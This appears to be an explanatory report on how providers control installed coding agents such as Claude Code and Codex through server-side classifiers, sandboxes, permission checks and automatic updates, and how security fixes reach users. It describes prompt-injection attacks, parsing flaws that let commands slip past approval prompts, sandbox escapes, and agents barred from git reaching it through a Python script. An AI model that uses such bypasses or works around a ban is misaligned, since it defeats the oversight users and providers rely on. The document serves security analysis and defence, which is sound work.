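# Automatic updates as a provider's means of control over coding agents installed on users' machines

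## Once a coding agent runs on a user's machine, what can its provider still reach?

A coding agent is a program that lets a language model do software work on a computer. It reads and edits files and runs commands and tests until the task is done or the user stops it. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Both companies also offer hosted versions, but many developers install the agent on their own machines, where it works among their files and passwords. The provider is the company that publishes the installed program, and it usually also serves the model. It has no staff overseeing each machine, but it can release new versions, which many installed copies download automatically. These versions bring security fixes, new defaults and new rules on what the agent may do without asking.

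It is only partly right to call automatic updates the provider's "remaining" control once a coding agent is installed. How right it is depends on which parts of the agent run on the user's machine and which run on the provider's servers.

The model, which does the reasoning, normally runs on the provider's servers. The harness is the program installed on the user's machine. It sends text to the model, carries out the actions the model outputs, and determines which of them need the user's approval. Anthropic calls Claude Code the harness and Claude the model inside it.

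The evidence suggests that the harness affects whether an agent catches an attack, even when the model stays the same. Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, planted bad installation instructions in the documentation of test projects and told several agents to set the projects up. In one test, the documentation pointed to an untrusted package server on the local machine. One harness caught the attack before installing anything in all 10 of its runs, while a different harness with the same model did so in 9 of 30. When the package server was moved to an outside web address, the first harness caught the attack in 0 of 10 runs and the second in 10 of 10, so neither was safer in both tests.

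### One request, step by step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), by an OpenAI engineer, traces what happens when a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file.

The harness first assembles the basic instructions for the model, which come bundled with the installed program unless the user substitutes others, and a list of the tools the model may call. It adds a description of the current permissions, any standing instructions from the user, the name of the working folder and, at the end, the user's sentence. The harness sends all this text to OpenAI's servers, which arrange it into the prompt that the model reads and add a system message at the top. That message outranks everything else in the prompt. OpenAI can rewrite the system message on its servers, but the bundled instructions change only when the harness does.

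The model then produces either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request for the harness to do something. Here it produces a tool call for a command that prints the README file. Nothing has happened on the user's machine yet, because a model can only return text.

The harness then determines whether to run the command. According to Anthropic, Claude Code in Manual mode stops before most file edits, shell commands and network connections and shows the user a permission prompt. Newer versions start in auto mode, where a second model, the classifier, reviews the riskier actions and the user sees few prompts.

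If the command passes, it runs with the user's privileges. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, this means the agent can run any command the user could run from the same terminal. A sandbox can narrow this access by using the operating system to restrict which files a command can touch and whether it can reach the network.

Finally, the harness appends the command's output to the conversation and sends it back for the next step. Codex resends the accumulated history with every request, partly so that OpenAI doesn't have to store it between steps. The loop can repeat hundreds of times before the model returns a final message.

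All prompts and model outputs cross the network, as Anthropic's *Data usage* confirms for Claude Code, so the provider can see them. Command output goes into the next prompt, so the provider also sees the text of any file the agent reads. The provider's servers generate each tool call, so the provider can inspect it before it reaches the user's machine. But the provider does not see files that no tool has opened, or the effects of a command beyond the text that comes back. For example, a tool call can start a script that deletes a thousand files and prints only "done", and the provider has to infer from the conversation what happened on the machine. Claude Code also sends operational metrics, but these contain no code or file paths, and the user can turn them off.

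Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026), in *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*, write that the vendor can read all of a user's prompts and files and can execute arbitrary commands on the user's machine. This is an upper bound, because the servers receive only what the harness sends and the harness can block commands. But a hosted model can request any file the user can open, and a harness that no longer asks the user for permission will generally send it. The harness's local checks therefore protect the user from the provider as well as from the model's mistakes.

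They also protect against a third party. Some of the text the model reads comes from web pages, documentation and other people's code, where an attacker can plant instructions that the model treats as orders. This is called prompt injection. OpenAI says it could make Codex leak the user's code, insert a backdoor, or delete files or databases. The provider can counter prompt injection from its servers, and the harness can counter it on the user's machine, using rather different tools.

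### What the provider can change from its servers

The most basic server-side control is the model itself. OpenAI trains its models to resist injected instructions and, as it said of GPT-5.3-Codex, to refuse clearly malicious requests such as stealing credentials. Retraining is slow, but once a new model is deployed, it answers the next request from every harness that uses it, including installed copies that have not updated for months.

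Classifiers, the automated filters that examine traffic to or from the model, are quicker to adjust. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, requests to GPT-5.3-Codex that looked like risky security work could fall back to the older GPT-5.2, and affected users could regain the newer model by joining an access programme. With the later GPT-5.6, OpenAI applies extra checks to some cybersecurity and biology requests in Codex, depending on the request and the account's recent activity. The user may see a notice that the checks will take time or that the content cannot be shown.

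Anthropic does something similar. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton reproduces an error that a security researcher received in a locally installed copy of Claude Code. According to the message, the request had triggered restrictions on cyber content. The message included a link to a form for verified professionals and a suggestion to use an older model if the refusals continued. Helton registered and received approval for dual-use security work a few days later. Anthropic has since split that programme into three access tiers. None of this required new code on Helton's machine; the installed program only had to be able to display an error.

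To guard against prompt injection, a probe on Anthropic's servers also scans file contents, web pages and command output for suspicious text before they enter the model's context. An attacker's text must pass through the provider's servers to reach the model, so the provider has a chance to catch it.

The provider still controls access to its service. Claude Code needs an internet connection and, when it connects to Anthropic directly, a paid subscription or a developer account. If the provider suspends that account, the agent stops at its next step. The provider can also choose which programs to serve. Anthropic bars other developers from routing requests through its subscribers' logins and reserves the right to enforce this without notice.

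When customers reach Claude through a cloud service such as Amazon Bedrock, Claude Code turns off most of its reporting to Anthropic by default. But before the agent's web-fetching tool opens a page, the harness still sends the site's hostname to Anthropic, which compares it with a blocklist. This check runs whichever company serves the model, unless the user disables it by changing one line in a settings file.

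### What sits only in the installed copy

The rest happens on the user's disk. The harness has to read a command and work out what it would do, which is hard because shell commands can contain other commands and refer to their targets through variables. Claude Code checks such constructions for attempts to delete important locations, such as the user's home directory, and no "allow" rule can approve a deletion that it recognises. Anthropic concedes that the check can miss some commands and does not replace a sandbox. Lists of forbidden commands have the same weakness. Vyskočil and colleagues cite reports of agents that were barred from using the version-control program git and reached the same functions through a Python script.

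Permission prompts avoid the parsing problem by leaving the judgement to a person, and they work if that person reads them. Vyskočil and colleagues expect that most developers will eventually choose "allow all", because approving each step removes most of an agent's usefulness. They did not measure this, but it fits the providers' own move towards automatic review.

The sandbox restricts commands without parsing them or relying on the user's patience to review each one. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex runs commands on a user's machine by default with no network access and with write access only to the current workspace. A command that tries to write outside the workspace fails. Codex enforces these limits with Apple's Seatbelt on a Mac, a combination of two isolation tools on Linux, and its own implementation on Windows. To go beyond them, it needs approval from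 the user or, if the user has chosen this, from a separate reviewing agent.

These protections have gaps too. Codex's sandbox covers its own shell tool, but Bolin notes that tools from outside suppliers, which connect through the Model Context Protocol standard, have to enforce their own limits. Users can also start Codex with both the sandbox and approvals turned off, or run Claude Code in a mode that skips nearly all permission checks.

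The last installed piece is the record of what happened. Claude Code keeps each session on the user's disk as plain text, for 30 days by default. Codex can export detailed logs of approvals and results to a collector the user specifies, but only if the user turns this on. Logs don't prevent the agent from doing anything, and a program running as the user may be able to alter them. Anthropic evidently considered this risk, since Claude Code's classifier blocks the agent from writing to its own session transcripts.

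### Where updates fit

In recent versions of Claude Code, auto mode can divide the work of approving actions between Anthropic's servers and the user's machine. The harness asks the servers to review an action as part of the ordinary model request, then enforces their verdict locally. If the server takes on the review but returns no verdict, the harness denies the action. Anthropic can also turn auto mode off remotely, in which case new sessions start in Manual mode and use the installed permission prompts.

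| Control | What it reaches | How fast a change acts | Who can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and its refusals (server) | Every answer and tool call | Next request, once the new model is in service | An attacker whose planted text gets past the training; a user who changes model |
| Request classifiers (server) | Text on its way to or from the model | Next request | Anyone who disguises a request well enough; a user who changes model |
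| Account and client checks (server) | Whether the harness gets an answer at all | Next request | A user with another account or another model supplier |
| Auto mode review (server and installed) | Single actions before they run | Next action for the verdict; next version for the code that enforces it | A user who switches mode; an action that misleads the classifier |
| Command parsing and permission rules (installed) | Commands before they run | First launch of a new version | A user who bypasses them; a command in a form the parser misses |
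| Permission prompts (installed) | Actions that the rules leave open | First launch of a new version | A user who approves everything |
| Sandbox (installed) | Files and network, for commands inside it | First launch of a new version | A user who turns it off; tools that run outside it |
| Local logs (installed) | Nothing; they only record | First launch of a new version | Any program that can write to the user's files |

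To change any of the four installed controls in the table, the provider has to wait for a new version to reach the machine and start. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's own installer checks for new versions at startup and periodically afterwards, and a new version takes effect the next time the user launches the program. The user can turn off these automatic updates.

Suppose a flaw in the Linux sandbox let commands write outside the workspace. OpenAI could not fix it from its servers, because settings that a harness fetches remotely can only turn on or off what the installed code already contains. Someone has to replace the code itself, and updates are the provider's remaining way to do that on thousands of machines it has no direct access to.

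That word is too strong for the provider's overall position when the harness is tied to a hosted model. In the same illustration, OpenAI could have a classifier block tool calls that looked like attempts to use the flaw, suspend accounts that kept making them, or, as a last resort, stop answering the affected versions. Each of these measures would take effect within one turn of the loop, which is faster than an update that depends on the user restarting a program.

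Server-side measures are imprecise. They work on text, and the servers receive only the harness's description of the sandbox's state, which a modified harness could falsify. They also cannot halt a command already running or restore what it deleted. Cutting off a version would stop harmless work along with dangerous work, so a provider with paying customers will presumably do it only for a serious flaw.

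The two kinds of control also depend on each other, which the word "remaining" obscures. Anthropic's server can rule on individual actions only if the installed code requests those rulings and follows them. Terminal sessions on its individual and team subscriptions need version 2.1.271 or later for this. Older versions send their own classifier requests instead, and users of newer versions can switch back to that method with a single setting. An update can therefore both repair the local part and give the provider's servers control over it that they did not have before.

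A provider can reach much less when the model also runs on the user's machine. Users can configure which server Codex connects to, and InfoQ (2026) points out that it can work with open models that users host themselves. If a developer downloads an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can obtain) and runs it with the harness on a machine without a network connection, the model's refusals are fixed in the file on the developer's disk. A provider has no account to suspend and no requests to inspect with a classifier, and the company that published the harness learns nothing about the session.

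Vyskočil and colleagues want programmers to keep the option of self-hosting a model, because no vendor can then read their prompts or withdraw the service, but they note that many leading models can't be self-hosted. With a self-hosted model, updates are the harness publisher's only remaining means of control. They are also weakest here, because a disconnected machine gets a new version only when its owner fetches one.

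## How does an update get onto the machine?

New harness code can reach a connected machine while the owner is doing something else. It travels through the update channel, the path from the provider's source repository to the running program. The provider's developers change the source, build a program for each operating system, sign it and publish it. The installed copy, or a person, then checks for a newer version, downloads it, verifies that it is intact and installs it. The update takes effect only after a restart, because the old version keeps running until someone closes it.

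The provider controls the steps up to publication. The later steps depend on how the user installed the program and how often they restart it, and most of the delay tends to occur in these steps.

### From a source change to a published version

OpenAI develops Codex in a public repository, so outsiders can see when a change enters the source and when a release first includes it. *Install and Update Codex CLI* (Crosley, 2026) gives these dates for a repair to the Windows installer. The installer computes a checksum of the archive it downloads (a short code that changes if the file's contents change) and stops if it doesn't match the one OpenAI published. This check was faulty in some PowerShell setups. OpenAI merged a repair into the source on October 6, 2026, and released it in version 0.162.0 on October 8. Another change in the same release had been in the source for six days.

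The build produces a separate program for each combination of operating system and processor. Anthropic's *Advanced setup* lists eight such combinations for Claude Code's package on npm, a public registry of JavaScript software. According to Anthropic's *Changelog*, that package switched to a native program in version 2.1.113, on April 17, 2026. The package now installs the same program as Anthropic's own installer.

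Anthropic then signs a list of checksums covering every build of the release. The macOS and Windows programs also carry signatures that the operating system can check. The Linux programs aren't signed individually, but Linux package managers automatically check the signature on Anthropic's repositories.

A new release reaches different distribution channels at different times. Crosley found that Codex 0.163.0 appeared on the code-hosting site GitHub at 21:30 UTC on October 15, 2026, on npm at 21:37, and on Homebrew, a package manager used mostly on Macs, at 21:44. WinGet, Microsoft's package manager for Windows, was still offering 0.161.0 that day, three stable releases behind.

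WinGet lags because OpenAI cannot publish there on its own. OpenAI's release process submits each version to Microsoft's public index, where someone has to merge the request. Between September 22 and October 7, twelve requests in a row were merged within a day of being opened, but several from the second half of August were not merged until September 11 or later. So even when a provider finishes a fix in two days, some of its users may wait weeks for it.

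### Claude Code's own installer

Anthropic recommends installing Claude Code with its native installer, which sets the program up to update itself. On macOS and Linux, the installer creates a folder that holds each version separately, and a link, called the launcher, that points to the version to run. When the user types "claude", the operating system follows the link.

Claude Code checks for updates at startup and during sessions. When it finds a newer version, it downloads and installs it in the background, and the update takes effect the next time the program starts. Users can also start an update with a command, and the command "claude doctor" reports the result of the last attempt.

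Some users replace the launcher with their own script. Updates still arrive in the versions folder, but the script determines which version starts, so a machine can have every fix on disk and still run old code. Until version 2.1.207, the updater overwrote such scripts each time it ran.

The user also chooses a release track, which determines the versions the installation receives. The "latest" track, the default for the native installer, delivers every release as soon as Anthropic ships it. The "stable" track delivers a version that is typically about a week old and skips releases that broke something important. The delay gives other users time to find bad releases first, but it normally delays security fixes by about a week too.

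Anthropic warns that a newly launched model may require a newer version of Claude Code than the stable track offers, in which case users who want the model immediately have to switch to the latest track. Switching back to stable would normally mean installing an older version, so Claude Code asks users whether to downgrade or keep their current version until stable catches up.

The default track depends on the installation method. Homebrew's plain "claude-code" package follows stable, and so do the commands that Anthropic gives for Linux package managers. Two developers who follow Anthropic's instructions on the same day, one with the native installer and one with Homebrew, can therefore get versions about a week apart. An organisation can prevent this by fixing the track in managed settings, the configuration that administrators impose on their users, but only for installations that read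 the track from Claude Code's settings.

### Installations through a package manager

A package manager is a program that installs and upgrades other software from a shared catalogue. Many developers prefer to manage all their tools with one. Claude Code's background updates are off by default for most installations made through a package manager.

| Installation method | How a new version normally arrives | What can hold it up |
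|---|---|---|
| Native installer | Claude Code downloads it in the background | The user does not restart; a custom launcher starts an old version |
| npm | Claude Code upgrades the package in the background | Claude Code may lack permission to write to npm's folder |
| Homebrew | The user runs an upgrade command | The user forgets; the catalogue lags behind the release |
| WinGet | The user runs an upgrade command | The same, and Windows locks the program while it runs |
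| apt, dnf, apk (Linux) | The user or an administrator upgrades it with other system software | The upgrade needs administrator rights |

npm is the exception among the package managers, since Claude Code can upgrade an npm installation itself. If it can't write to the folder, it shows a notice once, at startup. Users who upgrade by hand can also go wrong here, because npm's general update command respects the version range from the original installation and may stop short of the newest release. Crosley (2026), in *Install and Update Claude Code CLI*, describes the npm package as a legacy route that Anthropic has deprecated since version 2.1.15.

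Homebrew and WinGet users can opt in to background upgrades. According to Crosley, a setting available since version 2.1.129 lets Claude Code run the package manager's upgrade command and then prompt the user to restart. The command upgrades only Claude Code. On Windows it may fail because the system won't replace a running program, in which case Claude Code shows the user the command to run manually.

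The setting has no effect with the Linux package managers, because their upgrade commands need administrator rights and a harness normally runs with only the user's rights. Anthropic could presumably ask for administrator rights, but then a program that takes instructions from a language model would have far more power over the machine, and faster updates don't seem to justify that.

### Codex, desktop apps and editor extensions

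OpenAI has relied more on the user. When the Codex command-line program detects a newer release, it offers the command to install it, but installs nothing unless the user accepts. An older version just gives npm users a command to type. Since version 0.128.0, in April 2026, the command "codex update" has detected whether the copy came from OpenAI's script, npm or Homebrew and run the matching upgrade. It does not recognise WinGet installations.

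That changed in part on September 25, 2026. From version 0.157.0, Codex starts a background server by default for eligible interactive sessions, and this server can update itself. If the installation follows the latest track, the server checks for a new version five minutes after it starts and then every hour, installs any it finds, and restarts on the new code.

Updating the server can also update the user's own "codex" command, depending on the age of the installation. New servers have a separate package, so updating it doesn't change the command. A server first launched from an older script installation shares a package with the command, so the server's hourly check can update both. Two users who have declined every offered update could therefore be running different versions of the command. OpenAI labels the server experimental, so this arrangement may change.

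Chen (2026) explains in *Unlocking the Codex harness* that OpenAI's web app, command-line program, editor extension and desktop app all run on the same harness. But each installed product gets updates in its own way. OpenAI's *Windows* tells users of the Codex app to check for updates in the Microsoft Store, and administrators can also distribute the app through the Store.

Companies sometimes turn the Store off. In a post on OpenAI's community forum, *Codex installer fails when Microsoft Store services are disabled*, a user describes finding the signed package on Microsoft's servers and installing it by hand. The Store's update services stayed off afterwards, so the user would presumably have to install later versions the same way.

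A desktop update can also replace the product. On July 9, 2026, OpenAI merged the Codex app into a new ChatGPT desktop app. In *Moving to the new ChatGPT desktop app*, OpenAI told existing Codex users that they could update as usual to get a program that combined the coding agent with general chat and office work. Addigy, a company that manages fleets of Macs, reports in *ChatGPT and Codex Desktop App Merger* that the results did not always match OpenAI's description. On the Macs Addigy manages, the update installs only after the user closes the app.

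Anthropic's desktop app contains its own copy of the Claude Code command-line program. The app updates when the user chooses to relaunch it, but this step can fail. Anthropic's *Desktop changelog* records a May 2026 fix for updates that hung indefinitely because extra windows would not close.

Code editors can add further copies of an agent to a machine. Starting Claude Code in an editor's built-in terminal also installed or updated its extension for that editor until Anthropic ended this on November 4, 2026. Users now update the extension through the editor's extensions panel or with a command from a terminal outside the editor. Apple's development environment, Xcode, has its own Codex and Claude components. A user's post on Apple's developer forum, *Xcode Codex sign-in fails after updating OpenAI component*, describes a component update after which signing in to Codex no longer worked in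 Xcode, although the Codex app and command-line program on the same Mac still worked.

This makes it hard to say which version a developer is running. One laptop can hold terminal, desktop and editor copies of the same provider's agent, each at a different version. An administrator who checks only the terminal copy may miss a known flaw in the other two.

### Why a running session keeps the old code

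When a program starts, the operating system loads its code into a process, which uses that code until it ends, even if a newer file is installed elsewhere on the disk. In *Auto-Update or Inherit the Risk*, a review of Claude Code's security fixes written for the security company Backslash, Pik (2026) points out that background agents and sessions left open for hours still run the version they started with.

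According to Anthropic, a running Claude Code session reads parts of its program file from disk as it works and crashes if the file is deleted. The native installer therefore keeps any old version that a session on the same machine is using. It cannot detect sessions on other machines, so when several computers share a network folder, an update on one can crash the agent on another. Anthropic advises such sites to turn off Claude Code's own updates and install new versions themselves.

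Codex's background server avoids the long wait by restarting itself, but a restart can disrupt work. OpenAI warns that a manual update of the server, which also restarts it, may interrupt active or queued tasks. A provider therefore has to choose between leaving old code running and possibly stopping a task halfway.

The choice is most awkward for background agents. A developer at the keyboard can see a restart prompt and pick a convenient moment, but nobody is watching an agent left to work over a weekend, and restarting it may throw away hours of work. So the least supervised sessions may well run outdated permission checks the longest.

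Restarting doesn't help on many build servers, the machines that test a team's code each time someone submits a change. They often start each job from a container image, a frozen copy of a file system with the tools installed. If the image contains an old version of Claude Code, so does every new container. An update downloaded during a job normally disappears with the container when the job ends, so the version changes only when someone rebuilds the image with a newer version of Claude Code.

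### Following one fix to four machines

Suppose Anthropic publishes a security fix for Claude Code at 09:00 on a Monday. According to Anthropic's documentation, the stable track runs about a week behind, and an update takes effect only after a restart. For illustration, suppose also that the stable track's delay is exactly seven days, every native installation checks for updates at half past the hour, and downloads take no time.

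The first developer follows the latest channel. She opens Claude Code at 08:45 on Monday, closes it that evening and opens it again at 09:00 on Tuesday. The second keeps the same hours but follows the stable channel. The third also follows latest, but he starts a task at 08:00 on Monday that runs until 08:00 on Thursday, when he launches Claude Code again. The fourth machine is a build server whose team rebuilds its container image four weeks after the fix comes out.

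| Machine | Fix on disk | Fix running | Time since publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native installation, latest | Monday 09:30 | Tuesday 09:00 | 24 hours |
| Native installation, stable | Following Monday 09:30 | Following Tuesday 09:00 | 8 days |
| Three-day session, latest | Monday 09:30 | Thursday 08:00 | 2 days 23 hours |
| Build server with a frozen image | Monday four weeks later, 09:00 | The same time | 28 days |

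The fix reaches the first developer's disk after half an hour, but it doesn't take effect for another 23 and a half hours, until she restarts Claude Code. Checking for updates every minute wouldn't protect her any sooner, but restarting after lunch would cut the delay to about four hours. If she had first opened Claude Code at 09:05, just after the fix was published, she would still have started the day on the old version, because the check at startup prepares the update for the next launch.

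The third machine can also run two versions at once. If its owner opens a second terminal on Tuesday, the new session has the fix while the long task continues without it. Both sessions run under the same account and have access to the same files.

The user on the stable track could wait longer than eight days. If the release that contains the fix has a major regression, the stable track skips that release, and the fix arrives with a later version. The build server's wait, 28 days in this example, has no upper limit because it depends entirely on when somebody rebuilds the image.

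### How often new versions appear

Pik counted about 30 Claude Code updates in May 2026, and the version numbers support this count. Anthropic lists 2.1.126 as the last release in the week that ended on May 1, and Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.156 to v2.1.158 Major Updates* (2026) dates 2.1.158 to May 30. That makes 32 releases in the month, or slightly fewer if Anthropic skipped any version numbers.

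The later pace is harder to establish. The changelog has seven dated entries for the twelve days from October 30 to November 10, or about 18 a month. But Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* first recorded version 2.1.335 on December 3, so the numbering had advanced by 177 in a little over six months, or about 28 a month. Either some dated entries cover more than one version or Anthropic skips numbers. Codex releases are less frequent but still common. Crosley counted six stable ones between October 1 and October 15.

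At May's release rate, an installation on the stable track is usually about seven versions behind latest, and a container image rebuilt monthly can fall about 30 behind. A company that tested every Claude Code release before giving it to its developers would have had to approve more than one per working day.

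## Which security fixes arrive by update, and who misses them?

Claude Code's frequent releases mix security fixes with new features and cosmetic changes. Many of the fixes repair the harness's checks on which actions need the user's approval. Users on the native installer get these fixes automatically and only have to restart. Users who update by hand or pin a version may keep relying on a check that Anthropic already knows is faulty.

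### Why the checks need constant repair

The harness must predict what a command will do from its text alone, but the shell interprets that text by its own, more complicated rules. If the two interpretations differ, the shell does something the harness did not approve.

Pik explains that Claude Code kept "find", a program that searches for files, on a list of harmless, read-only commands. But find also has options that delete the files it finds or run another program on them. A user who set a rule allowing every find command, so that Claude could search a codebase without asking, had also allowed it to delete files and run any program. Anthropic stopped the rule from approving those options in version 2.1.113.

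A similar misreading caused CVE-2025-58764, a flaw listed in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-58764* (2025), an error in how Claude Code parsed commands let an attacker skip the approval prompt and run an untrusted command, though doing so reliably required prompt injection. NVIDIA's AI Red Team reported the flaw, which has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, and Anthropic fixed it in version 1.0.105.

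Fixing one error in how Claude Code reads commands doesn't fix similar errors. The program "sed" edits text as it passes from one command to another, and it can also write files. OSV's *GHSA-7mv8-j34q-vp7q* (2025) describes a parsing error that let sed commands write anywhere on the machine even though Claude Code had classed them as read-only. A later flaw, CVE-2026-25723, involved sed combined with another command, "echo". According to OSV's *GHSA-mhg7-666j-cqg4* (2026), it let an attacker write to Claude Code's own settings folder and to places outside the project. The attack worked only if the user had turned on "accept edits", a mode in which Claude Code stops asking about file edits. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.0.55.

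A more thorough parser would help, but it would take longer to run. Pik cites a flaw in which Claude Code, to save time, analysed only the first 50 parts of a compound command, so a forbidden command in position 51 got through. The harness can also ask the user whenever it can't parse a command, though this means more prompts. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.246 Major Updates* (2026) reports that Anthropic did this in August 2026 for malformed commands that end in an unfinished "and" or "or".

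File paths cause the same trouble, because the path to a folder can be written in several ways. Until version 2.1.154, Claude Code's block on deleting the user's home directory compared the path as literal text, so an extra slash at the end could bypass it. Pik notes that this safeguard had already needed a fix in April, because the sandbox's automatic approval skipped it.

An earlier flaw was in how Claude Code limited which folders it could open. According to GitLab, it checked only whether a path began with the same characters as the working folder, so a session limited to, for example, "/work/app" could also have opened "/work/app-secrets". In July 2026, Classmethod (2026) reported a fix for another error, in which a rule that allowed edits in one folder also approved writes to every folder of the same name elsewhere in the project. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic extended its path checks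 to copy and move commands that give the program's full location, such as "/bin/cp" instead of "cp".

Configuration files are harder still, because they can make another program run code, sometimes long after the harness has finished. Claude Code used to run Yarn, a package manager, to check its version before the user had confirmed that they trusted the project folder. Yarn can load code specified by the project's configuration, so a malicious project could run its own code that early, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025).

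Rapoport (2026), in *Every Codex Release Note Is a Security Receipt*, describes a similar flaw in Codex. Its "/diff" command uses git to show the user what has changed in a project, and git can run helper programs selected by the project's configuration. A careful user who inspected an untrusted project with "/diff" could therefore have run an attacker's code without a permission prompt or any action by the model. OpenAI fixed the flaw in version 0.136.0.

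The harness can also mishandle the rules meant to restrict it. Companies' managed settings can include lists that control which outside tools Claude Code may connect to through the Model Context Protocol. According to the release notes in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.154*, one invalid entry in those lists made Claude Code discard the entire managed policy, including unrelated rules. A typing error could thus remove an organisation's restrictions, and Pik says that no warning appeared.

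Engineers call this failing open, meaning that when a check breaks, the program carries on without it. Since version 2.1.154, Claude Code drops only the bad entry and reports it in "claude doctor". Eleven days after that release, Anthropic's *v2.1.169* fixed nearly the same fault in settings that Claude Code fetches from a server.

Codex had a similar flaw. Organisations can attach a hook, a script of their own that runs after a tool call and can block its result. In one mode, Codex recorded that the hook had blocked the result but passed it on anyway. OpenAI fixed this in version 0.141.0. In both cases, an administrator could have confirmed that the control was in place without discovering that it wasn't working.

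### How many fixes did Backslash find?

Pik and Rapoport work for Backslash, a company that sells security tools for AI coding, and their two studies are the most detailed public counts of these fixes. Pik's team reviewed every Claude Code release from version 2.1.89 to 2.1.162 (April to early June 2026). They found more than thirty security-relevant changes and matched each one to a version and date. They also reproduced some of the flaws in a laboratory by running the versions from before the fix.

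Rapoport's team did the same for the 14 stable Codex releases from 0.128.0 to 0.141.0, published between April 30 and June 18, 2026. They searched the release notes for words such as "sandbox", "credential" and "approval", then read the developers' explanations of the most important candidate fixes in the public source repository. Their table lists twelve fixes released over those seven weeks.

Backslash has a commercial interest in the result. Pik advises companies to inventory which versions their developers run, and recommends Backslash's product for doing so. Backslash also chose what counted as security-relevant. One of the twelve Codex entries is a redesign of how the program stores encrypted credentials, and Rapoport concedes that the option to encrypt them already existed. The true number may therefore be lower, but it may also be higher, because a keyword search misses any fix whose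 release note doesn't contain the keywords.

Providers don't label security fixes consistently, so someone had to pick them out. NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.113* reproduces the notes for version 2.1.113, in which Anthropic marked three lines with the word "Security". The same release also stopped Claude Code from running commands outside the sandbox without asking. That fix is listed without the label, between a fix for copying tables and a correction to a confirmation message, so a search for the label alone would miss it.

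A separate count suggests that Backslash didn't exaggerate much. Classmethod, a Japanese company that summarises Claude Code releases, classed 9 of the 47 changes in versions 2.1.213 and 2.1.214 as security-related. Both versions came out in July, after Pik's study ended, so security fixes were evidently still arriving.

The number of fixes is a weaker guide to how much danger any one user was in. Most of the thirty flaws mattered only under particular conditions, and few users will have met the conditions for all of them. The find flaw affected only people who had allowed every find command, and CVE-2026-25723 affected only people in "accept edits" mode.

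Pik also tells readers that anyone running a version older than a given release has every flaw fixed in that release or later. That is an upper limit, because Anthropic may have introduced some of those flaws after the user's version. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026), a flaw that let a malicious project escape the sandbox affected versions from 2.1.38 up to, but not including, 2.1.163, so a copy held at 2.1.37 never had it. New features bring new mistakes, and Pik himself says the fixes never stop because each release gives the checks more to handle.

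CyberScoop's *AI's constant patching treadmill can be a security problem* (2026) reports that before Pik wrote the study, colleagues objected that every software company finds and fixes flaws. Pik answered that coding agents differ in the pace. CyberScoop counted 16 versions of Claude Code and six of Codex in the first half of June 2026.

### Publishing a fix also informs attackers

An N-day is a flaw that is public and fixed but still present on machines that haven't updated, where N is the number of days since the flaw became public. Releasing a fix helps attackers because they no longer have to discover the flaw themselves. They can read what was wrong and look for someone who still runs the old version.

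Claude Code's release notes often name the faulty command or setting, which helps anyone trying to rebuild the attack. Codex's notes link to the source changes, where the developers explain what had been unsafe. Rapoport shows how little work remains after that. Codex includes a local server that other programs on the same machine can connect to, and until version 0.136.0 it also accepted connections from web pages. The team installed versions 0.135.0 and 0.136.0 side by side and sent both the same request, labelled as coming from a hostile website. Only the older version accepted it. The test needed no account or model, but it confirmed only that the guard was missing, and an attacker would still have needed further steps to do damage.

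SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* describes a case that suggests fixing flaws quietly is not a reliable way to hide them from attackers. The researcher Aonan Guan complained that Anthropic had fixed a way around Claude Code's network restrictions without a CVE number or a mention in the release notes. Anthropic replied that it had found and fixed the problem before Guan reported it, and that the fix had been in a public source repository since March 27, 2026, four days before it shipped. An attacker watching the repository could therefore have learned of the flaw before any user had the fix, while users who relied on the release notes would not have learned of it.

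There is little sign that attackers have exploited these flaws. Pik knew of no public evidence of attacks using the Claude Code flaws whose fixes he covered, and Rapoport knew of none for Codex. Radical Notion's *Anthropics claude-code Vulnerabilities*, an automated tracker, listed 34 CVE records for Claude Code in June 2026. Three had a public exploit, and none appeared in the US cybersecurity agency CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws.

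This is only partly reassuring. CISA can list only what somebody has detected, and a prompt injection attack may leave traces only in one developer's local logs, so victims may not notice it. Still, nobody has shown that these flaws have harmed users on old versions, and the case for updating quickly rests on potential harm.

### What notice do users get?

Pik's main complaint is that users aren't told to update. He writes that the only notice is a line in the changelog, with no advisory feed, alert or email.

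This is wrong as a general statement about Claude Code. Anthropic has published security advisories on GitHub since at least August 2025, and each names the affected versions and the version that fixes them. Public databases copy the advisories in a form that security scanners can read. For example, OSV's *GHSA-mmgp-wc2j-qcv7* (2026) describes a flaw that let a project skip the trust prompt. Third parties also offer email alerts, including stack.watch's *Anthropic Claude Code*, which by June 2026 had counted 12 published flaws for 2025 and 17 for 2026.

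Pik's complaint is better supported for the fixes he studied. He found more than thirty in about two months, while stack.watch counted 17 published flaws in about half a year. The two counts measure different things, but many fixes evidently reach users without an advisory or before one is published. For Codex, Rapoport found no CVE number for any of the twelve. OpenAI does issue advisories for some flaws, including a sandbox error fixed in Codex 0.39.0. In that advisory, which GitLab records, OpenAI told users of older versions to update immediately through their package manager.

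When an advisory does appear, it can come long after the fix. Socket's *@anthropic-ai/claude-code* listed version 2.0.55, which fixed CVE-2026-25723, as current by November 28, 2025, ten weeks before Anthropic published its advisory. GitLab's *CVE-2026-46406* (2026) documents another delay, for a flaw that let other users of the same computer read answers copied from Claude. The longest delay was for a flaw in Codex, which used to start tools named in a project's configuration without warning. OpenAI fixed this in the summer of 2025, according to Techzine's *OpenAI Codex CLI contained dangerous MCP security gap*, but Snyk's *Arbitrary Code Injection Affecting @openai/codex package, versions &lt;0.23.0* (2026) dates the CVE's disclosure to April 2026.

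| Flaw | Fixed version and when it was available | Advisory or CVE entry | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-25723 (Claude Code) | 2.0.55, by November 28, 2025 | February 6, 2026 | At least 10 weeks |
| CVE-2026-46406 (Claude Code) | 2.1.128, before May 28, 2026 | June 25, 2026 | More than 4 weeks |
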